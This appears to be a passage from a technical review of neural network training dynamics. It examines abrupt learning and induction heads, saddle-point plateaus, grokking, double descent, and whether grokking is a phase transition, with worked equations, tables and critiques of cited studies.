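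Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also acquired most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text, called in-context learning. They measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. When they altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement in this ability changed to match. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

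The change is visible in the training loss, so it is abrupt learning rather than grokking. It appears as a bump in the curve instead of a drop after a long plateau, presumably because a language model is learning many other things at the same time.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the change in a simpler setting in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a small transformer to choose the correct label from two that appeared in its input, out of five possible labels. The network first learned to pick one of the two at random. This was again a partial solution, since guessing between two labels gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, compared with 1.61 for guessing among five. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss suddenly dropped to near zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

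Singh and colleagues also found that a network can replace one mechanism with another during abrupt learning. Early in training, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A change of mechanism is therefore not enough to show that a network grokked.

### Why the drop is sudden

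Two weights are enough to produce a plateau. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is abx, and suppose the correct output is sx. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)². With small training steps, the weights change at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight. If both weights are tiny, they barely change, even though the error is large.

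Let a and b start at the same positive value, so that they stay equal, and let u = ab. Then du/dt = b(da/dt) + a(db/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u). Since a² and b² both equal u, this becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially at first and then levels off. If u starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

and u reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). For s = 1, this takes about 4.6 units of time from u₀ = 10⁻⁴ and 6.9 from u₀ = 10⁻⁶. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes ln(81)/2, or about 2.2 units, in both cases. Starting smaller makes the plateau longer but doesn't make the drop any slower.

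The table shows the case u₀ = 10⁻⁶. The last column is for a network with loss ½(1 − w)², where w is its only weight and starts at zero.

| Time | u | Loss with two weights | Loss with one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.497 | 0.0002 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.370 | Below 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.005 | Below 0.0001 |

Over the first four units, u grows about 55-fold every two units, but it starts so small that the loss hardly changes. On a logarithmic scale, u rises steadily throughout the plateau. The single-weight network has no plateau, because its rate of change, 1 − w, is largest at the start.

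At a = b = 0, both rates are zero, so a network that started exactly there would never learn. This point is a saddle rather than a minimum of the loss, because increasing a and b together lowers the loss, while making one positive and the other negative raises it. The training loss plateaus while the network is near this saddle.

When a task has several parts, training can pass near several saddles. Suppose a task has two independent parts, with s = 1 and s = 0.5. The network has a separate pair of weights for each part, again starting from u₀ = 10⁻⁶. The first part reaches half strength at time 6.9 and the second at time 13.1. The total loss starts at 0.625, falls to about 0.125, pauses there, and then falls to zero. During the pause, the network is near a second saddle, having learned the first part but barely started on the second. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

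Theorists have used it to explain plateaus in transformers, but Gopalani and Hu point out that these results need strong assumptions, including a simplified form of attention and starting weights close to zero. The two-weight network shows how a plateau can arise, but it doesn't prove that the plateau in neighbouring sums arises the same way.

Still, larger networks also have parts that are useful only together. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this explains why induction heads form suddenly. One head records previous tokens and another uses those records, so each is useless without the other. In their account, random starting weights probably contain faint versions of both, which create a small gradient toward strengthening each one. As one improves, the other becomes more useful, so progress accelerates.

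For sparse parity, Barak and colleagues analyse an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums of the bits together. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, just as a's rate of change depends on b. They prove that when k is at least 3, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of 49% or more, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

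The two-weight network also suggests that abrupt learning and grokking depend differently on the size of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights make the wait longer in the two-weight network, whereas larger ones make it longer in grokking, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. This compares a toy calculation with experiments on full networks, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that shrinking the starting weights to get rid of grokking could produce a plateau in the training loss.

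### The same task with fresh and limited data

The best evidence that the two phenomena are related comes from experiments that keep the task the same and change the data. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict the repeated tokens in sequences of random tokens where one stretch appears twice, as 1 6 2 does in 4 1 6 2 9 1 6 2. Because the tokens are random, the previous token alone never helps predict the next one, so the network needs the complete induction circuit.

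When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on new sequences at every step, they saw abrupt learning. Training and test loss stayed together and dropped sharply as the induction heads formed. They then changed only the supply of data, restricting the network to 512 sequences with the same weight decay, and saw grokking. The training loss fell while the test loss stayed high, and the test loss dropped sharply later.

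They got the same two results on a simpler task, in which the network receives a sequence of numbers from 0 to 19 and has to find the only one that is 10 or more. The network learned suddenly when trained on fresh data and grokked when trained on 512 examples. In five-digit addition with fresh data, the loss curve has several small drops as the network learns different digits of the answer.

Sparse parity follows the same pattern. Barak and colleagues varied only the number of training strings. With weight decay and an intermediate number of strings, their networks reached zero training error but generalised much later. This is useful support because their task and networks differed from those of Nanda and colleagues.

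*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) provides a weaker example. Each task is a small regression problem in which the transformer receives several inputs with their target values and has to predict the target value for a new input. With a single attention head, training from some random starts made almost no progress for a long time before the loss dropped suddenly. With two heads, learning was fast from every start they tried, so this plateau depended on the architecture.

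They then trained a transformer block, which adds a further processing layer after attention, on a fixed set of 8,192 tasks. The test loss rose steeply and then dropped suddenly, almost to their target of 0.2, but they had to tune the learning rate and batch size carefully to get this. They describe the curves as grokking-like and leave a proper investigation to others. They say that most of their experiments used no regularisation, but not whether this one did. The result shows that grokking-like curves can appear during in-context regression, but because they had changed both the network and the data, it can't show which change produced the curves.

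### Is grokking abrupt learning plus limited data and regularisation?

Nanda and colleagues propose, based on their results, that some tasks have a general solution that is hard to reach, so a network learns it suddenly even with unlimited data. With limited data, the network can memorise first, because memorising doesn't need several parts to work together, and regularisation later moves it to the general solution. On this view, grokking's sharp late rise in test accuracy is the same event as the sharp drop in training loss with fresh data, except that in grokking the network already fits its training set.

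This explanation partly accounts for why the generalising circuit develops slowly, which Varma and colleagues assumed. It would be slow for the same reason that a plateau is long. The fresh-data runs support this, because the sudden change appears there with no memorisation to overcome. But a full explanation of grokking in these networks would then also have to explain the plateau, and current explanations of the plateau are incomplete.

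The three ingredients also produce grokking only in some amounts and forms. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with the larger modulus 401. Networks trained on 20% or 30% of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 5% or 10% never did. Trying six strengths of weight decay at 30% made no difference. Grokking may occur in a narrow range between 10% and 20%, or the smaller training sets may have needed much longer runs.

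Whether grokking occurs also depends on the kind of regularisation. On addition mod 113, a penalty on the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights never produced grokking at any of the three strengths tested. One proposed explanation is that this penalty pushes the network to concentrate its computation in a few neurons, while the algorithm for modular addition needs to spread it over many. In a typical run with no regularisation, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the generalising circuit did not form.

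Linear models are a more serious problem for the explanation. When a linear model trains on unlimited data by gradient descent with small steps, its loss above the minimum is a sum of decaying exponentials. Each exponential falls fastest at the start, so their sum does too, and the loss can't plateau and then drop. The single-weight column in the table is the simplest case. Yet ridge regression, a linear model, fits a small training set early and generalises thousands of units of time later. It has the limited data and regularisation that the explanation requires, but not the sudden change.

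Whether ridge regression groks depends on the definition. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as involving a sudden improvement in test loss, so they could exclude ridge regression, whose test error declines steadily and only looks like a drop on a logarithmic axis. Their explanation would then hold, but it wouldn't cover everything that researchers study as grokking. If a long delay is enough, ridge regression qualifies and a sudden change isn't necessary. This second definition is more useful here because the delay distinguishes grokking from abrupt learning. Under it, their explanation accounts for why the late rise is so sharp in small transformers, but not for delayed generalisation in general.

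An experimenter could test this in neural networks by training Barak and colleagues' wide networks on a small fixed set with weight decay. These networks learn sparse parity without a plateau when trained on fresh data. If they still fitted the fixed set early and generalised much later, grokking would not require a sudden change in neural networks either. If there was no delay either, Nanda and colleagues' explanation would be considerably stronger.

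## How does grokking differ from double descent?

Like grokking, double descent ends with an improvement that the middle of the curve gives no reason to expect, and a single training run can show both. In double descent, test error must fall and then rise before this improvement, whereas in grokking a long time must pass after the network has fitted its training set. Test performance need not have been better earlier in training for grokking to occur.

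### Double descent in model size and in training time

Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2018, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern to work by Opper about three decades earlier. The paper shows double descent in both a linear model and a ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, tested three families of networks. Within each family, they varied the width and gave every network the same long training. On the image tasks, they could also add label noise by giving a chosen share of the training images random wrong labels. These labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise them. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

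| Networks | Task | Label noise | Test error near the interpolation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18s | CIFAR-10 | None | Plateau |
| ResNet18s | CIFAR-10 | 15% | Peak |
| ResNet18s | CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| Five-layer convolutional networks | CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| Six-layer transformers | German–English translation | None | Peak |

More label noise, more training examples and randomly altered copies of the images all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak to wider networks. These shifts are stronger evidence that the peak is linked to the interpolation threshold than its position in any one series. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise strengthens the peak and moves it to larger models, but adds that not every deep learning task produces a peak.

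Researchers call double descent within one training run epoch-wise rather than model-wise. Nakkiran and colleagues saw it in wide ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, where the test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set by the end, the test error fell and then rose without recovering, while in the smallest it only fell. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar experiment, also with 20% noisy labels, in which the threshold was a width of 15 and only wider networks went through epoch-wise double descent within 4,000 epochs.

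Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity to cover both forms of double descent. It is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches a training error of about zero. Widening the network or training it for longer raises this number. They conjecture that raising it lowers test error, except when it is close to the actual number of training examples, where test error may rise. The conjecture is informal. They had no principled cut-off for "about zero", so they used a training error of 10%, and they don't know what sets the width of the range where test error may rise.

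### Why barely fitting the data is harmful

Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the double descent peak. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of p features, each an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear model with these p features trains on n examples whose targets contain random noise of variance σ². If no set of weights fits every example exactly, the model uses the weights that minimise the squared error. If many sets fit exactly, it uses the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also reaches when it starts from zero.

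The noise in the training targets adds this much to the average squared error on new inputs:

σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1

σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1

For n = 100, this gives:

| Features | Test error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11σ² |
| 50 | 1.0σ² |
| 90 | 10σ² |
| 98 | 98σ² |
| 102 | 100σ² |
| 110 | 11σ² |
| 200 | 1.0σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² |

From 99 to 101 features, the average is infinite.

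A single training example shows where the second formula comes from. The smallest weight vector that fits an input x with target y is yx/|x|². If noise changes the target by ε, the weights change by εx/|x|², which causes an average squared error of ε²/|x|² on new inputs. When x has p random features, the average of 1/|x|² is 1/(p − 2), so the noise adds σ²/(p − 2), which is the formula with n = 1. With 12 features, the noise adds σ²/10. With only one feature, x is sometimes very close to zero, and fitting the noise then takes a very large weight.

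With 100 training examples, a model with 100 features has exactly one way to fit them all, and this usually requires large weights along directions in feature space where the training inputs barely vary. Those large weights cause the high test error. A model with 50 features can't fit all the noise and averages much of it out. A model with 200 features fits all the noise, but it can spread the fit over many features, so the weights stay small.

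Nakkiran and colleagues think something similar happens in deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one network of that size fits the training set, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its other predictions. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, some of which do little damage to its other predictions. In support of this, they found that averaging several networks helps considerably near the threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured complexity separately for training and test inputs on CIFAR-10 and concluded that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen images.

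The formulas leave out the error that arises because a model with more features than examples recovers only part of the signal. They therefore explain the peak, but not whether the second descent ends lower than the first. They also show that extra data can increase the error. With 110 features, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the error due to noise from 0.85σ² to 11σ². *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect, and Nakkiran and colleagues found it in translation, where some transformers had a higher test loss when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences.

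### Telling the two apart in a single run

Model-wise double descent is easy to distinguish from grokking because each point on its curve is a different network. Epoch-wise double descent is harder to distinguish because both it and grokking are plotted against training time, and in both cases the training error is already low when test performance improves.

In Nakkiran and colleagues' networks, test error fell early in training, then peaked at about the time the network fitted its training set. A network that groks typically still performs near chance on test data at that point. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) report in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that Power and colleagues used this difference in timing to distinguish the two, since generalisation in grokking comes far beyond the interpolation threshold.

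The difference matters for early stopping, which ends training when held-out performance stops improving. In epoch-wise double descent, early stopping keeps the network near its first minimum in held-out error, which may be nearly as good as the second, but in grokking it ends training before the network has generalised at all. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent is not expected under ordinary practices such as early stopping, and suggests that this is why studies of scaling in language models generally don't show it.

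The choice of metric can make grokking look more like double descent than it is. During grokking, test loss often rises and then falls, while test accuracy stays flat and then rises. On division mod 97, a network that gives all 97 answers equal probability has a cross-entropy of 4.6 and an accuracy of about 1%. If it then memorises its training set and becomes so confident in wrong test answers that it gives the right one a probability of one in a million, its test loss rises to 13.8, but its accuracy can hardly fall. When the network later learns the rule, its test loss falls, which gives the loss curve the shape of double descent.

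Davies and colleagues repeated the division run and plotted it three ways. Accuracy shows plain grokking, the logarithm of accuracy shows a small double descent, and the loss shows a large one. The small bump in accuracy has its own cause. Early in training, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which answers about 1% of the table and lifts accuracy slightly above chance. Accuracy on the other questions then falls below chance. Each answer occurs exactly once per divisor in the table, so an answer seen with one divisor in training is never right for a held-out question with the same divisor.

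A peak in test loss alone is therefore weak evidence of double descent as Nakkiran and colleagues describe it, because their image experiments measured the share of wrong answers. A peak that comes long after the network has fitted its training set, as in the original division run, belongs to grokking. The horizontal axis also matters. Liu and colleagues plot test loss against weight norm instead of parameter count, and they point out that their U-shaped curve therefore doesn't conflict with double descent.

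### Proposals that unite them

Davies and colleagues argue that grokking and epoch-wise double descent both occur when a network learns different patterns at different speeds. Their model has three kinds of pattern: a quick heuristic that generalises well, memorisation, which is slightly slower and generalises badly, and a slow pattern that generalises well and that training eventually favours. The share of training examples that pattern i can handle at time t is

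pᵢ(t) = γᵢ/(1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

where γᵢ is the largest share it ever handles, αᵢ its speed and bᵢ the time at which it is halfway there. If several patterns handle the same example, the model averages how well they generalise, except that the slow pattern overrides the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorisation handles every example and never generalises, while the other two patterns always do. Changing only the shares that those two can handle turns double descent into grokking:

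| Stage | Test accuracy if the heuristic handles 70% and the slow pattern 90% | Test accuracy if the heuristic handles 0% and the slow pattern 100% |
|---|---|---|
| After the heuristic | 70% | 0% |
| After memorisation | 35% | 0% |
| After the slow pattern | 93.5% | 100% |

This shows that one set of equations can produce both curves, but not that networks contain such patterns. The equations could also produce many other curves, because each pattern has its own speed, share and timing.

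Davies and colleagues also claim that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time, so they predict that something like grokking should appear as networks get wider. They trained transformers of different widths on division mod 97 for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, test loss fell, rose rapidly around the width at which the networks fitted the training set, and then fell again, and test accuracy rose at larger widths than training accuracy did. They call this model-wise grokking. However, every network stopped training at the same step, so the narrower ones may simply have needed more steps to generalize.

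In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) start instead from Varma and colleagues' account of competition between circuits, in which a network generalises only if its training set exceeds a critical size. They found that wider networks have a smaller critical size on addition mod 113. A network of width 64 reached near-perfect held-out accuracy with 3,000 training pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Wider networks could also memorise more random answers.

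Together, these trends can produce double descent. A very narrow network can't memorise its whole training set, so it has to learn part of the rule to reduce the training loss. A somewhat wider network can memorise everything, so it can reduce the loss without learning the rule. In an even wider network, the critical size falls below the size of the training set, and the network groks.

| Training pairs | Held-out accuracy as width increases from 4 to 100 |
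|---|---|
| 2,600 | Rises, falls to zero at widths of 24–40, then partly recovers |
| 3,000 | Dips at widths of 28–36, then continues to rise |
| 4,000 or 5,000 | Rises throughout |

Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip, and with 3,000 examples of (a + b)² mod 113, accuracy did fall to zero at width 24. These results are stronger evidence than a similarity between the shapes of two curves, but they all come from small arithmetic tasks.

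Grokking and double descent are still distinct in this account. Double descent is a curve across networks of different widths, and grokking happens during the training of those at the wide end. The dip also has a different cause from the peak in linear regression. Addition tables contain no noise, and the dip disappears with enough data, whereas in the regression formulas more data only moves the peak to models with more features.

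de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, propose that training consists of a fast phase of fitting and a slow phase of compression, in which the network discards details of its inputs that don't help predict the answer. They trained a two-layer transformer without weight decay on division (they give the modulus as 96) and on composing permutations of five objects. They tracked mutual information, which measures how much a network's internal signals reveal about the input. On division, three things happened between steps 1,000 and 10,000: test accuracy began to rise, test error began its second descent, and mutual information with the input began to fall. On permutations, all three happened at around step 100,000.

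The agreement with mutual information is interesting because mutual information is a separate measurement. Test accuracy and test error agree almost automatically, since they come from the same outputs of the same network. The error curve presumably shows the loss, because an error rate that starts at about 99% can't rise enough to produce the pronounced hump described. The runs therefore link grokking only to its own loss curve. Linking it to double descent in image networks would require finding the same timing in those networks.

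### The saddle-node argument

Truong and colleagues argue that the two are mechanistically distinct, on the grounds that epoch-wise double descent in a "multi-task linear model" is a saddle-node bifurcation. This is a change in which a stable resting point and an unstable one meet and vanish. The standard example is

dx/dt = r + x²

When r is negative, x has resting points at −√(−r) and √(−r), which merge at r = 0. When r is slightly positive, x no longer stops, but it still slows down where the resting points used to be. The full passage takes π/√r, or about 31 units of time for r = 0.01 and 314 for r = 0.0001. This time is proportional to r^(−1/2), so the exponent is 1/2. Truong and colleagues contrast this exponent with the much steeper growth of the grokking delay.

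They neither derive this claim nor cite a derivation, and they don't define the model. The claim can't be right for ordinary linear regression, where gradient descent with small steps follows dθ/dt = −A(θ − θ*). Here θ* is a best fit and A is a fixed matrix that depends on the data. This equation has either one resting point or a continuous set of them, so resting points can't merge and vanish. Yet according to Davies and colleagues, Pezeshki and colleagues had already explained epoch-wise double descent with a linear model that learns different features at different speeds.

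A model that multiplies weights together could have a saddle-node bifurcation, but not every such model does. In the two-weight network that produced a plateau, the resting points u = 0 and u = s cross as s passes through zero, and neither disappears. For a fixed small starting value, the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/s, not 1/√s as it would be near a saddle-node bifurcation.

Comparing the exponents is a separate problem. The exponent 1/2 describes how a waiting time diverges near a critical value. Truong and colleagues' delay grows exponentially with the weight norm, and they found no norm at which it becomes infinite, so they have no exponent to compare with 1/2. They are also inconsistent about the conclusion. In their review of earlier work, they place the two phenomena in different universality classes (groups of systems that share critical exponents), but in their discussion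 they decline to claim this because they tested only a limited range of sizes. Even a correct derivation would apply only to one linear model's behaviour over time, not to model-wise double descent.

### What a shared explanation would establish

The best argument that grokking and double descent share a cause is that similar interventions work on both. Davies and colleagues cite experiments by Heckel and Yilmaz, who removed epoch-wise double descent by adjusting the step sizes of different layers so that the layers learned in sync. They also cite work in which a higher learning rate for the layer that encodes the symbols made a simple model grok sooner. If both phenomena come from a mismatch in learning speeds, speeding up the slow part of a network should help in either case.

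Grokking and double descent would still be separate phenomena, because each can occur without the other. In the ridge regression example, where the correct output is always zero, test error can fall throughout the run, so there is a long delay without a peak. The linear calculation across model sizes produces a peak, but it doesn't include training time, so it can't show a delay.

Grokking and double descent can also share an explanation while the networks' internal features change in opposite directions. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) analyses both phenomena by separating a network's internal features from the final layer that turns them into answers. It measures how robustly the features separate the different answers. On three standard grokking tasks, between about 5% and 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test data came before test accuracy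 began its late rise, so the features were improving while accuracy was flat. In an image network with epoch-wise double descent, which vanished without label noise, the features got worse as test accuracy fell. This is only one example of double descent, but it means that "two speeds of learning" can describe both curves without specifying whether a network's features are improving or deteriorating while its test performance is poor.

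## Is grokking a phase transition in the physicist's sense?

Nobody has yet shown that grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The best evidence comes from Bi and colleagues, who trained networks on modular addition. As the modulus grew, the networks' internal structure changed more sharply with the amount of training data. A system with a true phase transition should behave this way, but a crossover could produce the same pattern over the moduli they tested. Their result also concerns a network's final state, whereas grokking is unusual for how long the network takes to reach that state.

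### What the strict claim requires

At normal pressure, water boils at 100 °C and its density falls about 1,600-fold. Temperature is the control parameter, and density can serve as the order parameter. A strict claim that grokking is a phase transition needs both kinds of parameter and a system size that can grow. As the size grows, the change in the order parameter must become sharper and approach a singularity.

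Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain the role of size by comparing it to adding up many continuous functions, whose sum can approach a discontinuous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system of size d is in either state A or state B, and that the odds of B are e^(dg), where g is the distance of the control parameter from its critical value. The probability of B is then

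P(B) = 1/(1 + e^(−dg))

This probability rises from 10% to 90% over an interval of width 4.4/d, which is 0.44 for d = 10 and 0.0044 for d = 1,000. At infinite size, it jumps from 0 to 1. If another system has odds of e^(10g) at every size, the two systems have identical curves at d = 10, but the second has only a crossover, because its interval stays 0.44 wide however large the system becomes.

The jump between A and B is a first-order transition. Near it, both states are about equally likely, so repeated measurements of the order parameter form two peaks. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump, but its fluctuations diverge. For example, a magnet gradually loses its magnetisation m as it is heated to a critical temperature T_c. With t = (T − T_c)/T_c, *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard relations near t = 0:

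m ∝ (−t)^β for t < 0, χ ∝ |t|^(−γ), ξ ∝ |t|^(−ν)

The susceptibility χ measures the fluctuations, and the correlation length ξ is the distance over which parts of the magnet fluctuate together. In a magnet of length L, ξ can't exceed L. It reaches L when |t| is roughly L^(−1/ν), and χ is then roughly L^(γ/ν). The peak in χ therefore grows as a power of the size, whereas in a crossover it levels off. Physicists call this comparison between sizes finite-size scaling.

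A single steep learning curve can't distinguish these cases because it comes from one system size. It also plots performance against training time, so it shows how one system changes rather than how the final state depends on a control parameter.

Several papers use the word "phase" more loosely. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) divides diagrams of training settings into four "phases": comprehension, grokking, memorisation and confusion. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) describes a "complexity phase transition" by analogy with phases of matter. These descriptions can be useful, but a border on a diagram need not sharpen as the system grows.

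Clauw and colleagues measured synergy, the information that groups of neurons carry only in combination, and redundancy, the information they share. They divided training with low weight decay into five stages, and an early peak in synergy seemed to predict grokking. However, they trained only five networks per setting and say the prediction needs statistical tests. Synergy is therefore a possible progress measure. Testing it as an order parameter would require experiments at several sizes.

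### How Bi and colleagues tested for a transition

Bi and colleagues treated the modulus p as the system size and f, the fraction of the addition table used for training, as the control parameter. They kept the same two-layer transformer and training recipe throughout.

Their order parameter comes from the network's internal vectors for held-out pairs. They found the directions in which these vectors vary most and calculated

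m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others)

The value of m is 0 if the top five directions contain half of the variance, 2.2 if they contain 90%, and 4.6 if they contain 99%. A network that has learned to add with a few cosines and sines should concentrate its variance in a few directions, so its m should be high. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last part of each run.

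At small p, m rose gradually as f increased. At larger p, the rise was steeper and stayed near the same fraction. To locate a possible critical point, they used a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool in physics:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets mean an average over 50 networks with different random starts. Near a continuous transition, the curves of U against f differ in steepness from size to size, but they should all cross at the critical fraction. Bi and colleagues found such crossings, and their position did not drift significantly as p increased.

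They then took the variance of m across the 50 networks, multiplied by 50, as the susceptibility. They found the peak susceptibility for each modulus p and compared two formulas for how it depends on p: a power law, which grows without limit, and a function proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They scored both with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra constants. The power law scored clearly better, and a finer sweep near the crossing widened the gap.

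| | First sweep | Finer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Moduli | 13 primes from 53 to 251 | 6 primes from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Networks trained | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Fraction at which the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC lead of the power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Minimum of U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

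Both formulas have two adjustable constants, so the AIC lead depends only on how well they fit. If each modulus contributed one point, the squared error of the levelling-off formula was about 2.4 times that of the power law in the first sweep and 16 times in the finer one. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the first sweep, with AIC leads of 9.2 and 8.7.

A negative minimum in U can be a sign of a first-order transition, because two coexisting groups of networks can produce one. For example, if a fifth of the networks have m = 1 and the rest have m = 0, then ⟨m²⟩ and ⟨m⁴⟩ are both 0.2, and U = 1 − 0.2/0.12 = −0.67. But Bi and colleagues found only one peak in the distribution of m near the crossing, even at the largest moduli. A lopsided distribution with one peak can also make U negative (an exponential distribution gives −1), so they left the order of the transition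 unresolved.

### Is the modulus a good measure of size?

Bi and colleagues chose p because a wider or deeper network is a different model, while a larger prime gives a larger version of the same task. This is reasonable, but increasing p also gives the network many more examples of each number. When f is 0.4, each number appears in about 42 training pairs for p = 53 and about 318 for p = 397.

The network's internal vectors have 128 dimensions regardless of p, so it can give every number its own perpendicular direction only if p is at most 128. All six moduli in the finer sweep are above this limit. Bi and colleagues expect the fixed width to matter at values of p far above those they tested, but it could start to matter within the tested range.

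The number of training steps is also fixed, at 40,000, with batches of 512 pairs. At f = 0.4, this allows more than 10,000 passes through the training set for p = 53, but only about 325 for p = 397. Truong and colleagues' experiments with fixed weight norms showed how a step limit can make slow grokking look like a failure to grok. Part of the boundary that Bi and colleagues found could likewise be a result of the step limit.

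Nanda and colleagues' results also cast doubt on a fixed critical fraction. At their standard weight decay, their networks needed more than 30% of the table for p = 53 but between 10% and 20% for p = 401, and the fraction may keep falling as p grows. The results don't directly conflict, because the two groups used different networks and Bi and colleagues measured internal structure rather than accuracy. Measuring accuracy and m in the same networks at much larger moduli would show whether both have the same fixed boundary.

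### How strong is the case against a crossover?

Bi and colleagues compared the power law with only one alternative, the curve 1 − e^(−bp), which they say doesn't represent every possible crossover. This curve is steepest at the start, so it can't fit a peak that grows faster than linearly in p. The power law would fit better in that case, even if the peak levelled off at larger moduli.

For example, the function p²/(p² + 1000²) eventually levels off at 1, but between p = 53 and p = 397 it grows 49-fold, close to the 56-fold growth of p² itself. Bi and colleagues used moduli spanning less than a factor of ten, so this kind of eventual leveling off is hard to rule out. They also couldn't obtain stable critical exponents. Their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which sizes they compared.

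Another weakness of the crossings is that U depends on where m is zero, which no symmetry determines here. In a magnet, up and down are equivalent, so symmetry sets the zero. Here, m is zero when the top five directions contain half of the variance. Moving this zero changes U without changing the fluctuations. If half the networks have m = 1 and half have m = 3, then U is 0.45, but subtracting 1 from every value reduces it to 0.33. Bi and colleagues acknowledge the missing symmetry and use U mainly to look for crossings. They also describe m as always positive, although their formula gives a negative value when the top five directions contain less than half of the variance. Using three directions instead of five gave consistent crossings, but using ten weakened the result.

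All 50 networks at each p and f also had the same training set, so one unusual choice of pairs could have affected all of them.

Still, this is much better evidence than an S-shaped curve from one run. If the curves had not sharpened, the crossings had drifted, or the fluctuations had levelled off, that would have counted against a transition.

### The final state and the delay

A network that generalises at step 2,000 and one that generalises at step 30,000 can finish with the same m. Bi and colleagues' test is therefore about which solution a network reaches with a given amount of data, which is close to the question behind Varma and colleagues' critical data size. The test doesn't by itself explain the grokking delay.

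A transition between final states could still contribute to the delay. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until an ice crystal starts to form. Similarly, a network might continue to memorise long after the general solution has become favoured. Testing this would require measuring how the delay changes near the critical fraction at several moduli.

### First-order transitions in a solvable network

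Rubin and colleagues derive a first-order transition for two-layer networks trained with weight decay and random noise. They consider the network at equilibrium, after it has trained so long that the probabilities of different weights no longer change. For each neuron, they define an order parameter Φ that measures how closely its weights match the pattern needed for the task. With d input dimensions, the probability of Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)) for some function S, so when d is large, Φ is very likely to be near the lowest minimum of S.

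At first, the only such minimum is at Φ = 0, where neurons don't respond to the pattern. With more data or less noise, other minima become equally low, and some neurons move to them while others stay at Φ = 0. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixture to water droplets in vapour. Eventually, all the neurons match the pattern.

Rubin and colleagues tested the theory on a target with a linear part and a cubic part. Their smallest networks had 700 neurons and 150 inputs, and trained on 3,000 examples. As they increased all three numbers together, a sharp transition appeared at a noise level of about 0.18, where the networks began to learn the cubic part. They estimate that a network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn it. This is good evidence for a transition in feature learning, the process that Kumar and colleagues think causes grokking.

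Its connection with the grokking delay is weaker. Rubin and colleagues vary noise, data and width rather than training time, and they say that their main approximation "washes out" the generalisation effects associated with grokking. They show elsewhere that the feature changes also occur with finite datasets that have a generalisation gap. But for modular addition, their training set contains every pair, so there are no held-out pairs on which to measure delayed generalisation. They also add an unusual weight penalty to make the equations solvable.

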